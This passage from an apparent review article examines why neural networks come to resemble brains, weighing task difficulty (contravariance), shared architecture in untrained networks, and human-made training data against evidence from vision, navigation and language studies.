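Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They leave open whether brains are solutions of this kind.

A minimal solution has no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. Artificial networks often have many more weights than they need, but *m* counts units in one layer, and a network with many spare weights can still need most of its units. Yamins and Nayebi think *m/d* is often moderate or high, because larger language models keep improving when they also get more data and computation, which suggests that the models use the extra capacity. They haven't measured *m*. One way to estimate it would be to remove units from a layer until the network's performance drops.

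The zippering theorem also assumes that the weights are generic, meaning that they don't belong to a rare set of exceptions. Weights picked at random would have zero probability of being in that set. But training doesn't pick weights at random, so it could in principle favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason why it would, but they consider the question open.

Agreement in the last layer may be the hardest condition for a brain to meet. Two networks that have learned the same labels have similar outputs almost by definition. But a monkey doesn't sort what it sees into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and it isn't obvious which part of its brain would count as the last layer.

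Contravariance has some direct support from artificial networks. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one moment to the next. On harder tasks, networks with different starting weights developed more similar patterns of activity over time, although their weights became more different. The theory predicts this, because many arrangements of weights can carry out the same computation.

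Yamins and Nayebi also use the requirement of a shared task to distinguish their claim from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task, which should match very closely. The Platonic hypothesis is about solutions to different tasks in the same world, such as classifying photographs and predicting text, and these should match less closely.

Brains and networks probably perform tasks that overlap but aren't identical. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a loose overlap could explain why a linear map finds some shared information, but not why the match is large, follows the order of the layers and improves with performance. Researchers now dispute whether the match does improve with performance.

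### Better performance and brain similarity

In the 2014 study by Yamins, Hong and colleagues, networks that were better at categorizing objects also better predicted the responses of monkey neurons. If task difficulty forces networks towards the brain's solution, this trend should continue as networks get better at the task.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the relationship between a network's accuracy and how well it predicts neural responses had reversed. They tested 135 networks on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 images, but the experimenters shifted each image so that the neurons responded to one part after another. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict these responses less well. A network with 84.9% accuracy did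 no better than one with 74.3%. Newer architectures, more training images and training without labels didn't solve the problem.

A follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), located the turning point. On the monkey recordings that Yamins and colleagues had used, the best predictions of the neurons' responses improved as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variance. Beyond that, the best predictions got worse as accuracy rose. The trend covers only the best predictors at each level of accuracy, so it doesn't mean that every improvement in accuracy made a network less similar to the brain.

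Linsley, Feng and Serre also examined standard implementations of hundreds of networks, 111 of which classified images about as accurately as people. Below the turning point, networks that were more accurate or had more training data matched the neurons better. Above it, none of the design choices they examined, including architecture, size and training data, explained why some networks matched the neurons better than others.

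They suspect that highly accurate networks rely on features that primates don't use. To find out which features people use, they asked players of an online game to mark the parts of an image that mattered for recognising the object. They then compared these marks with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. As networks became more accurate, agreement first rose and then fell sharply. Some of the more accurate networks relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

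An experiment in the 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained six networks both to recognise objects and to rely on the parts of the image that people had marked. These networks predicted the responses of monkey neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did. So the architectures were capable of a closer match, but classifying ImageNet didn't require it. In terms of the contravariance principle, that task left several solutions open, and training on the human markings ruled some of them out.

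A different measure also shows a decline. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared only the information useful for telling categories apart. For a pair of categories such as chairs and boats, they found the direction in a system's activity that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction shows how strongly the system's activity favours one category. They then tested whether the chairs that were more boat-like in one system were also more boat-like in another.

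The average correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57, but the average between a monkey and a network was only 0.29. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match the monkeys less well (a correlation of −0.70 across 43 networks). This is a serious problem for contravariance, because the principle most clearly predicts agreement on information relevant to the task. The networks were about as similar to each other as the two monkeys were. Training networks to resist misleading changes to images made them much more similar to each other, but no more similar to the monkeys.

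Other researchers have found a plateau or a continued rise. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, so that differences in training method wouldn't distort the comparison. Similarity to monkey neurons followed this curve, on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible score:

$$S = 0.48 - 0.55\, C^{-0.16}$$

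*C* is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. Each tenfold increase in *C* closes about 31% of the remaining gap between the score and its upper limit of 0.48. But the networks' pattern of mistakes kept getting closer to that of primates, and would eventually match it perfectly if the fitted curve holds. Networks can therefore become more similar to primates in what they confuse without becoming more similar in how their units respond.

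When Gokce and Schrimpf trained networks on handwritten digits, an easy task, the networks' match with the brain hardly improved. This fits the contravariance principle, but handwritten digits also look nothing like natural scenes, so the statistics of the images could explain the result equally well.

The main evidence for a continued rise comes from *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The language models were given the photographs' captions. Model performance correlated with brain alignment at 0.53 for vision models and 0.89 for language models. Part of the disagreement with Linsley's group may come from the recordings, since an fMRI voxel averages over many neurons. Shen and colleagues also used a different measure, centred kernel alignment, which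 is related to representational similarity analysis and doesn't involve fitting a linear map.

Yamins and Nayebi predict that, among networks that perform well, linear maps should track performance better than either representational similarity analysis or centred kernel alignment. The differences between measures so far don't obviously support this. In vision, the clearest declines have appeared with linear maps, while centred kernel alignment has shown a rise. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to test the prediction properly.

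Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training and found that brain similarity rose before performance did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher performance. But if much of the similarity appears before a network can do the task well, it may come from something easier that the network learns first.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that brains and networks may both learn general-purpose features suited to the statistics of natural scenes. These features help with object recognition, so brain similarity and performance initially rise together. Further gains in performance could then come from solutions that have little in common with the brain's. On this account, much of the early trend that seemed to support the task-difficulty explanation was due to shared statistics.

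Their own experiment shows that an ordinary score for how well a model matches a brain region may reveal little about whether the two share a solution. They compared 47 models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos, and very different models matched a given region about equally well. They then checked whether a model that matched one region also had that region's pattern of similarity to all the other regions. These patterns were highly consistent between people, but every model reproduced them less well than another person's brain did.

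A defender of contravariance can reply that primates and networks are no longer doing the same task. Cao and Yamins always required the network's task to be a good stand-in for what the animal evolved to do, and the last few percentage points on ImageNet may reward skills that a monkey doesn't need. The largest networks may also have spare units, in which case the theorems don't apply to them. Cao and Yamins had recommended networks just large enough for the task.

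These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the original claim. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce a brain-like solution, because ImageNet is difficult and the networks that perform best on it have become less like the brain on several measures. The task also has to be the right one. Until researchers can independently identify which tasks a brain region solves, it will be hard to tell whether a poor match is evidence against the principle or only against the choice of task.

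### Grid cells in navigation networks

The same issue arises with grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that help animals keep track of where they are. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. An animal can estimate its position by adding up its movements, a process called path integration. When researchers trained recurrent networks to do this, some units developed similar hexagonal patterns. This looked like an especially clear case of a task forcing a network to arrive at the brain's solution.

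Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this in 2022, finding that the grid-like units depended on design choices beyond the task. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) had already reported that grid cells emerged in navigation networks only "under a proper setting of training parameters". It also reported grid-like behaviour in networks that had no memory and were doing tasks unrelated to space. If grid-like units depend on training settings and also appear in networks that don't navigate, they are weak evidence that navigation has only one solution.

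*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of grid cell theories, is more favorable to the task explanation. It describes how a requirement to represent position efficiently is enough to produce hexagonal patterns, but the patterns of different units point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns the patterns into a single module. Several kinds of recurrent network have now produced such modules.

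However, path integration wasn't the only constraint on these networks. One had to predict the activity of artificial place cells, each of which responded to the network's position according to a particular curve. In other cases, the researchers designed the division into modules themselves. According to the review, no trained network has yet been reported to do path integration the way hand-built models of grid cells do, with cells that combine position and direction. So grid cells may well follow from a suitable combination of constraints, but path integration alone doesn't seem to guarantee them.

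### Does next-word prediction matter in itself?

For language, researchers dispute whether brains and networks share a task at all. If brains also constantly predict the next word, contravariance would lead us to expect the link that Schrimpf and colleagues found between next-word prediction and brain similarity.

Antonello and Huth, in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, favour a different explanation, in which prediction matters because it is a good way to learn general features of language. A brain could share those features without predicting words itself.

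Caucheteux and King found that the middle layers of language models matched the brain best. Shen and colleagues likewise found a peak between about three-eighths and five-eighths of the way through their models, although the match stayed fairly stable after that. These results give this explanation some support, because a language model makes its prediction in its final layer. If brains and models shared prediction itself, one might expect the best match near the end.

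Their results also show that brain similarity correlates with a variety of abilities. Across the language models, its correlation with test scores was 0.77 for following instructions, 0.76 for difficult mathematics and 0.83 for a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This fits the idea of general features but isn't strong evidence for it, because models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, and these were all large language models whose basic training was to predict text.

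If Antonello and Huth are right, the zippering theorem can't explain the similarity between language models and the brain, because their last layers needn't match. A looser form of contravariance could still hold if understanding a sentence and predicting its next word have many of the same requirements. Training the same network on the same text for a task other than prediction would test this.

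## Shared architecture

Some of the similarity between neural networks and brains seems to exist before training. GPT2-xl reached about half the noise ceiling with random weights, and Caucheteux and King's random networks also scored above chance. The architecture must contribute something, so studies of untrained networks can show what it contributes.

### What random weights can do

Even a network with random weights responds to its input in an orderly way, because the weights stay the same from one input to the next. The architecture largely determines how the responses depend on the input. Convolutional networks share several relevant features with the visual cortex: local receptive fields, pooling, a hierarchy of layers, and distributed coding.

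Simple cells each respond to a small part of the visual field, called their receptive field, and a convolutional unit likewise takes input from a small patch of the image. Neighbouring points in a photograph often belong to the same edge or surface, so even a random weighted sum over a patch carries information about local structure, whereas a random sum over scattered pixels mixes unrelated parts of the scene.

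Pooling combines one filter's responses at many nearby positions, for example by averaging their squares. Suppose the image consists of regular stripes with contrast *A*, and *f* stands for their spacing and angle. The average squared response of a filter with weights *w* is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,A^2\,\lvert \hat{w}(f) \rvert^2$$

where *ŵ(f)* measures how strongly the filter's own weights vary with that spacing and angle. The position of the stripes doesn't appear in the formula, so the pooled response is the same wherever they fall. It is largest for whichever stripes happen to fit the random weights best. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex, called complex cells, also prefer a certain angle and spacing but tolerate shifts in position.

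Stacking these layers makes each unit depend on a larger part of the image than units in the layer below. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* gives some evidence that stacking can make a network more similar to animals even without training. Rats and an untrained network had to tell objects apart despite changes in position, size or rotation. The network's pattern of accuracy came closer to the rats' from layer to layer, although the study compared the network with the rats' behaviour, not their brain activity.

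In distributed coding, many units take part in representing each input, and each unit takes part in representing many inputs. A wide random layer of this kind preserves a good deal of the similarity between inputs. If each of *N* units has random, normally distributed weights and turns negative totals into zero, then for two inputs *x* and *x′* at an angle θ to each other,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i(x)\,h_i(x') \;\approx\; \frac{\lVert x\rVert \lVert x'\rVert}{2\pi}\left[\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\right]$$

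Here *hᵢ(x)* is the response of unit *i*. On a scale where two identical inputs have a similarity of 1, inputs 60 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.61 and inputs 90 degrees apart have 0.32. The right-hand side does not depend on the individual weights, so two wide layers with completely different random weights will produce nearly the same table of similarities and match closely under representational similarity analysis.

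Applying identical filters across the whole image only crudely approximates the layout of the cortex, according to xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021). *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes local connections, shared filters and hierarchy as hardcoded knowledge about the spatial structure of images. On this view, the architectural explanation depends on the world's statistics, because local receptive fields help only because neighbouring points in real scenes are related.

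### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

In 2025, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested how well architecture alone, without training, could predict visual responses in the brain. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes how they built untrained convolutional networks, vision transformers, and fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the layer below. They widened each network's last layer, adding orders of magnitude more random features. They then used linear maps to predict recordings from macaque V4 and inferior temporal cortex, and human fMRI responses from early to high-level visual areas.

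Widening the last layer helped all three kinds of untrained network at least a little, but it helped the convolutional networks far more. They sometimes predicted responses in monkey inferior temporal cortex about as well as AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In humans, the best untrained networks came close to AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its performance in higher areas. Untrained transformers and fully connected networks predicted brain responses much less accurately, even with equally wide last layers.

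Kazemian and his colleagues also removed parts of the convolutional design. When they took out the step that turns negative values into zero, performance dropped sharply and extra width no longer helped. This is expected because, without a nonlinear step, every unit is a weighted sum of pixels, however many layers there are. A linear map from a million such units can therefore predict only what a linear map from the pixels could.

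They then rearranged the pixels so that each filter received scattered points instead of a connected patch. The number of parameters stayed about the same, but the predictions got worse and extra width helped less. So the advantage of convolutional networks depends on local filters receiving images in which neighbouring points are related, not on size alone.

The best untrained network was nevertheless poor at recognising scenes, and a simple classifier did far worse with its features than with AlexNet's. This is a problem for the task-difficulty explanation, since a network can predict cortical responses fairly well without solving the task that supposedly forced the two to converge. However, AlexNet dates from 2012 and is a modest standard of comparison. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, Wang and Ponce (2025) cautiously conclude that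 structure alone "can help to explain" the match.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports an even stronger result. An evolutionary search selected the convolutional designs that best matched the brain. With random weights, the resulting networks matched the brain better than trained image classifiers did, both with a linear map and with representational similarity analysis. But selecting designs this way builds information about the brain into the architecture. The experiment therefore shows how much architecture can contribute in principle, but not how much it contributes in networks whose designs engineers chose for other reasons.

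### Untrained networks and language

For language, *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of a transformer produce the match with the brain before training. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention then mixes information between tokens by taking weighted averages of their lists. A transformer usually has several attention "heads", each with its own way of setting the weights.

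AlKhamissi and colleagues started with the random token lists and added one component at a time. They compared each version with brain recordings, using the 4,096 units whose responses differed most between sentences and strings of made-up words. Neuroscientists identify the brain's language regions in a similar way.

The last token alone scored close to zero. Adding attention raised the score a lot, and averaging all the tokens did almost as well. Using more attention heads raised the score further, as did passing the result through the same attention layer a second time. Adding information about word order did not improve the score.

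How the text was split into tokens also mattered. A method that breaks rare words into more pieces worked better than one that gives every word its own token, probably because the number of pieces gives the network information about how common a word is. How common a word is also affects how people respond to it.

The final design, SUMA, has only attention and a step that rescales the activity, and applies the same random weights twice. The table compares SUMA with both untrained and trained versions of a small GPT-2 model on five sets of recordings. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the first three sets while designing SUMA and kept the last two for testing.

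| Recordings | SUMA, untrained | GPT2-Small, untrained | GPT2-Small, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading short passages | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Listening to stories | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Reading word by word (electrodes) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Reading varied single sentences | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Reading a Harry Potter chapter | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

SUMA had the highest average, but this does not necessarily mean that training is unnecessary. It did worse than the trained model on the varied sentences, which were not used in the design. These sentences may be the better test, because they offer less repeated context for an untrained network to exploit.

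The method of choosing units may also have put trained models at a disadvantage. Earlier studies usually used the layer that matched the brain best, whereas this one used units from across the network. A trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.01 on the stories, against 0.24 for its untrained version. Training seems unlikely to remove almost all of such a model's similarity to the brain.

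AlKhamissi and colleagues point to other problems with the data. On the word-by-word recordings, untrained models scored high even when they received an equally long sequence of random tokens instead of the real sentence. The best models also routinely exceeded the estimated noise ceiling, and the results differed between datasets and between measures.

An untrained language network represents each token with a fixed random list of numbers, so two sentences that share many tokens end up with similar representations. But the lists for "dog" and "puppy" are no more alike than those for "dog" and "carburettor". The network's representations contain information about which words occur and roughly how common they are, but none about what the words mean. They could still match the brain's fairly well on passages that keep returning to the same subject in the same words.

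In SUMA, as in the brain's language regions, activity differed more reliably between real and made-up words than between ordered and scrambled ones. Consistent with this, Fodor and colleagues found that language models and brains agree less about sentences that differ mainly in word order. But a network with no information about word order should also respond more to the difference between real and made-up words, so SUMA could share this feature with the brain without being very similar to it.

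### Untrained networks that agree with each other

A comparison of language models suggests that architecture also accounts for much of the similarity between networks. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Using centred kernel alignment, they found an average similarity of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. They conclude that transformers start out alike because of their design, and that training makes them less similar.

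This study included no brain recordings, so it can't show whether the untrained models resembled a brain. Two networks can have similar representations without being very brain-like, as in Chen and Bonner's untrained control. If training makes language models less like each other but more like the brain, similarity between networks is a poor substitute for a brain comparison.

The number 0.864 is also less impressive than it looks. For two tables of activity *X* and *Y*, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted, the measure is

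$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Suppose that both tables contain pure noise, with *n* inputs and *p* units each. They have nothing in common, but the expected score is still about *p*/(*p* + *n*). With 800 inputs and 4,096 units, this gives 4,096/4,896, or 0.84. The reason is that in a space with so many dimensions, random responses to different inputs are all about equally far apart, so the two tables of distances look alike.

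Real networks don't produce pure noise. The inflation may still affect the trained and untrained models differently, even though they had the same number of units, because it is largest when activity varies about equally in many directions, and training can change that. Usama and Chang acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to the ratio of inputs to units. The trained models also scored between 0.83 and 0.90 on subsets of the same problems, which suggests that the values depend heavily on how the comparison is set up.

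A second measure supports the ordering, though. The overlap between two models in each problem's five nearest neighbours was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, whereas noise would give less than 0.01. So the untrained models probably were more alike, which isn't very surprising given how closely wide random layers agree in theory.

### What training adds

Training usually makes a considerable difference to how well a network matches the brain, which is evidence against architecture explaining most of the match. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* compared models with brain recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*. Among untrained models, recurrent networks fit best, but training consistently improved the fit across a set of brain regions.

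*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) separated the built-in parts of a vision network from the learned parts. Each of the network's 11 layers applied fixed filters that respond to edges at various angles, then combined their outputs. Only the combinations could change with learning. Passi and colleagues first set them without labels or a task, by finding the main ways in which the filter outputs varied across natural images.

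Training on just 1,000 images made the network clearly better than its untrained version at predicting fMRI responses in the human ventral visual cortex, the pathway for recognising objects. Training it further to classify the same images improved the predictions again in the later layers. So a good architecture may greatly reduce how much data the network needs, though the network still has to learn.

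Passi and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what the units in the last layer responded to. Participants saw a group of 24 images that all strongly activated a unit, or all did the opposite, and chose which of two other groups it resembled. Guessing would give 50%. People were right 68% of the time for the untrained network and 87% for the network that had learned from 10,000 images without labels. A conventional network trained on a million labelled images reached 96%. When only the last layer learned, accuracy was 60%, which suggests that the network had to build its features step by step.

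Another objection is that very different architectures match the brain about equally well after training. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with fMRI responses to 62 object images in human inferior temporal cortex. All nine predicted the responses well after training and fitting. *When representations align* also notes that vision transformers match human responses to natural images about as well as convolutional networks do.

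Together with Kazemian's results, this is strong evidence against a purely architectural explanation. Untrained transformers were much less brain-like than untrained convolutional networks, but trained transformers caught up, so they must have learned from data much of what convolution supplies from the start. A convolutional design is therefore one way to get brain-like representations, but it isn't necessary.

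### Biases that all current networks share

A defender of the architectural explanation can reply that transformers and convolutional networks have much in common. Both apply the same weights to different parts of an image, which a vision transformer first cuts into patches. Both stack layers that compute weighted sums followed by simple nonlinear steps, and both spread information over many units. Training also works the same way in both, reducing the error through many small changes to the weights. If these common features cause the match, swapping one design for the other wouldn't remove it.

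*When representations align* offers some theoretical support. Its theory of learning ignores the details of the architecture and assumes only that the network can be any smooth function, so small changes in the input cause only small changes in the representation. The theory still describes some aspects of how representations develop in a range of deep networks. Many behaviours depended on architecture, but some were the same in all sufficiently flexible networks. Smoothness could therefore be one of the deeper biases that networks share with each other, and quite possibly with brains.

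This reply is plausible but hard to test, because nearly every network in these studies has the features in question. Testing it properly would require systems that do the same tasks in a different way, for instance by storing examples and looking them up, or by manipulating explicit symbols. Few such systems perform well enough to compare. The model with separate slots for sentence roles that Fodor and colleagues tested is a small step in this direction, and its slightly better match weakly suggests that distributed networks lack something the brain has.

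The explanation also becomes too broad if any feature common to all successful networks counts as shared architecture, because no comparison between networks could then count against it. The narrower claim about convolution and local receptive fields makes predictions that researchers can check, and some have held up.

### Early and late stages of vision

The architectural explanation works best for early vision. In a doctoral thesis, Farahat (2025) reports that sufficiently complex convolutional networks with random weights predict neural responses well in early visual cortex, but not in late visual cortex. This fits the results of Kazemian and colleagues in humans.

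*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares an untrained network with networks of the same design trained by four different learning rules. In the primary visual cortex, the untrained network matched human fMRI responses better than one trained with backpropagation, the standard method. The advantage remained after controlling for differences in how the networks rescaled their activity. In inferior temporal cortex, there was no detectable difference in how well the networks matched the responses, even though their accuracy at classifying images ranged from 10% to 75%.

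The untrained network's correlation with the primary visual cortex was only 0.053, so the match was weak and its advantage over the trained networks was small. The training images were also probably much smaller than the test images, which may have put the trained networks at a disadvantage. The failure to find a difference in inferior temporal cortex is hard to interpret for the same reasons, and the other studies did find that training improved the match there.

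*Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) used fMRI data from 414 people. In higher cortical areas, people's representations were similar even where the spatial layout of their activity differed a lot. Differences in layout were correlated with differences in representation only in areas under strong architectural constraints, such as sensory and motor cortex. Physical wiring may therefore limit representations more tightly near the senses than in higher areas.

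The untrained network's 70% of AlexNet's performance in higher visual areas may overstate how much of the match architecture explains. If that figure compares correlations, the untrained network accounts for only about half as much of the variation in the brain's responses as AlexNet does, since 0.7² is 0.49. The two networks may also predict partly different aspects of those responses. Random filters can respond to textures, shapes and coarse layout, all of which differ between real categories, but they have no basis for grouping a sofa with a stool.

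Architecture can probably explain much of the match between networks and brains in early vision, and a substantial minority of it in higher visual areas. In language, it can explain some sensitivity to which words occur and how common they are. Similarities based on meaning must come from learning, and current networks learn mostly from material that people made.

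## Human-made training data

The human choices behind a network's training data may carry information about how human brains divide up the world. A network that learned from enough of these choices could come to resemble a human brain even if other ways of representing the world would work just as well.

### How human choices reach a network

Text is the most direct way for human distinctions to reach a neural network. People's words mark the distinctions they care about, and a language model has to learn those distinctions to predict the next word. For example, English speakers distinguish a borrowed book from a stolen one, although the two may look identical, but they have no everyday words for trees that lean left and trees that lean right. Representing the first distinction therefore helps a language model predict text much more than representing the second.

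Human influence is less obvious in photographs. People mostly photograph things that interest them, from about eye level, with the subject near the middle. Researchers call this photographer bias. As a result, holiday pictures rarely show the undersides of tables.

The contrastive learner that Huh and colleagues analysed shows how this bias could affect representations. It represents two things as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict, as measured by the PMI. Suppose that people record a scene containing *a* and *b* with probability *s(a,b)*. A network trained only on the recorded scenes then learns

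$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\text{recorded}}(a,b) = \mathrm{PMI}_{\text{world}}(a,b) + \log \frac{s(a,b)\,\bar{s}}{\bar{s}(a)\,\bar{s}(b)}$$

Here *s̄(a)* is the average probability of recording a scene that contains *a*, and *s̄* is the average over all scenes. The extra term is zero if people record every kind of scene equally often.

For example, suppose dogs and children each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 1%, as they would by chance. Their PMI in the world is 0. Now suppose people are ten times as likely to photograph a scene with both as any other scene. Dogs and children then each appear in about 17% of the photographs and appear together in about 9%. Their PMI in the photographs is log 3, or about 1.1, so the network represents dogs and children as related.

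A person's brain could learn the same association if it learns mostly from what the person pays attention to, because people tend to look at the things they would photograph. The brain and the network would then match partly because they share *s*, and not only because they share the world.

Labels record how people sort things. ImageNet's 1,000 categories, for instance, include more than a hundred breeds of dog. But networks don't seem to need labels to form representations similar to the brain's. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* describes a 2021 study in which Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues compared vision networks with monkey neurons. Networks that learned without labels, by contrastive learning, predicted neurons' responses in the primary visual cortex, V4 and inferior temporal cortex about as well as networks trained on categories.

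Human choices also affect the brain experiments. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, a widely used set of fMRI recordings, people viewed photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Networks often learn from very similar photographs, so researchers mostly test the match between networks and brains on the kinds of scenes that people like to photograph.

### Captions that predict the visual cortex

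If people's descriptions carry information about their visual representations, a network trained only on text should help predict activity in the visual cortex. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues tested this in *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025), using the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. Each photograph already had one-sentence descriptions from five other people.

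Doerig and colleagues passed these captions through MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and averaged the five lists for each photograph. Although MPNet never received the photographs, its lists predicted activity across much of the higher visual cortex, with a linear map and with representational similarity analysis. The linear predictions were nearly as good as predictions from the average response of the other seven people.

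The linear map also worked for new sentences. When Doerig and colleagues compared its predictions for five sentences about people and five about places, the differences appeared in the brain's known face, body and place areas. They then fitted a reverse map, from brain activity to MPNet's lists, and looked up the closest match among 3.1 million captions. The matching caption often accurately described what the person had seen.

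Full captions matched the brain better than the names of the objects in each photograph, even when MPNet processed both. They also did better than the captions' verbs alone and, outside early visual cortex, their nouns alone. Averaging the lists of numbers for separate words worked less well than processing the whole sentence, so the match partly depends on how the words combine. Word order mattered little, since MPNet's lists for scrambled captions correlated at 0.91 with those for the originals.

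Doerig and colleagues also trained vision networks on 48,000 COCO photographs that were not in the brain experiment. The networks learned to predict the MPNet embedding of each photograph's caption from the photograph alone. Control networks with the same design and starting weights learned to name the object categories in the same photographs. The caption-trained networks matched higher visual areas better than the controls did. In the ventral and parietal regions, they also outperformed all 13 other models tested, some of which had learned from hundreds of millions of images. In the lateral region, their advantage over one of those models was not statistically significant.

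The control experiment is good evidence that human descriptions can make a network more brain-like, because the two sets of networks differed only in what they had to learn. But people made both training targets, and a caption such as "a man walks a dog along a beach" contains more facts about the scene than the labels "person" and "dog". The better match could come from those extra facts, and might occur even if they didn't come from a person.

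Doerig and colleagues favour something close to the shared-world explanation. They suggest that language models match the visual cortex because the models have learned statistical regularities of the world from text. The small number of training images can also be misleading, because MPNet had already learned from a huge amount of text, and the version used in this study had been trained to give similar lists of numbers to different captions of the same COCO photograph.

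A simpler reason the captions should predict viewers' brain responses is that someone had already looked at each photograph and picked out what mattered before MPNet processed the text, so much of the visual interpretation was human. The prediction then partly compares one person's interpretation of a scene with another's, through text. That may also be why people's similarity judgements of captions predicted viewers' brain responses in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*. The people in the scanner had to remember the scenes, so they may also have silently described them to themselves, which Doerig and colleagues could not rule out.

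*Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) also reversed the test. People read captions, and vision networks received the photographs the captions described. The vision networks predicted activity in the language cortex almost as well as language models did. The researchers also generated new images for each caption and averaged the networks' responses to them. Averaging over more images improved the predictions. Pictures and sentences about everyday scenes therefore share a lot of content that helps predict brain activity. That content could come from the scenes or from the people who chose and described them.

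### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Victoria Bosch, Rowan Sommers, Adrien Doerig and Tim Kietzmann treat human-made data as part of a broader explanation in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026). "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the part of the world that a system can sense and act on, and has reason to care about. Bees, for instance, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but they can't see red.

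According to the hypothesis, a system's representations are compromises between all the constraints it develops under. An animal's constraints include its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply. A network's include its architecture, training data and objective. Two systems will have similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap, so the usual result should be that some systems share some representations.

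On this view, more information isn't always better. Bosch and colleagues cite an estimate that processing the whole visual field as sharply as its centre would require a brain about ten times larger. For an animal that has to escape a predator, responding quickly to a blurred shape may be more useful than forming a detailed image. A network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to detect tumours need different features, and neither has a better model of the world than the other.

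The hypothesis would explain why such different networks all seem to match the brain. Vision networks learn from pictures that people took of human surroundings, and they learn categories that people named or features that suit human purposes. Their designs also borrow from biology. The networks may therefore be a small, human-centred subset of possible systems. If so, agreement among them doesn't show that all capable systems would agree.

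Bosch and colleagues contrast their Umwelt hypothesis with what Hosseini and colleagues called the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while unhappy families differ. In that scenario, good representations converge and differences between systems are mostly errors. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that many differences are systematic and useful to the systems that have them.

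The first evidence comes from comparing species. The Bogong moth has visual neurons that help it navigate by the stars, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor where people have three. Bats and dolphins use echolocation, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Species differ even when their environments overlap. These differences are strong evidence against a single representation that all animals approach. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that representations agree to the extent that their inputs share information, because many of these animals receive different information.

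People also differ systematically, and those from different cultures can be susceptible to different visual illusions. Experience changes the visual cortex, which can develop specialised responses to written words, to cars in car experts, and to Pokémon characters in people who played the games as children. Standard vision models rely more on texture than people, who mostly recognise objects by their overall shape. Most networks also fall short of the noise ceiling, so they fail to capture something that human brains have in common.

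Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between networks that varied only in their random starting weights, but these fit their hypothesis less well. Such networks share an architecture, data and objective, so it is hard to see what the differences could be adapted to. Chen and Bonner's results raise a similar problem, because the dimensions found in only one network almost never resembled the brain. This is roughly what the Anna Karenina scenario predicts, although their networks all came from the human-centred region.

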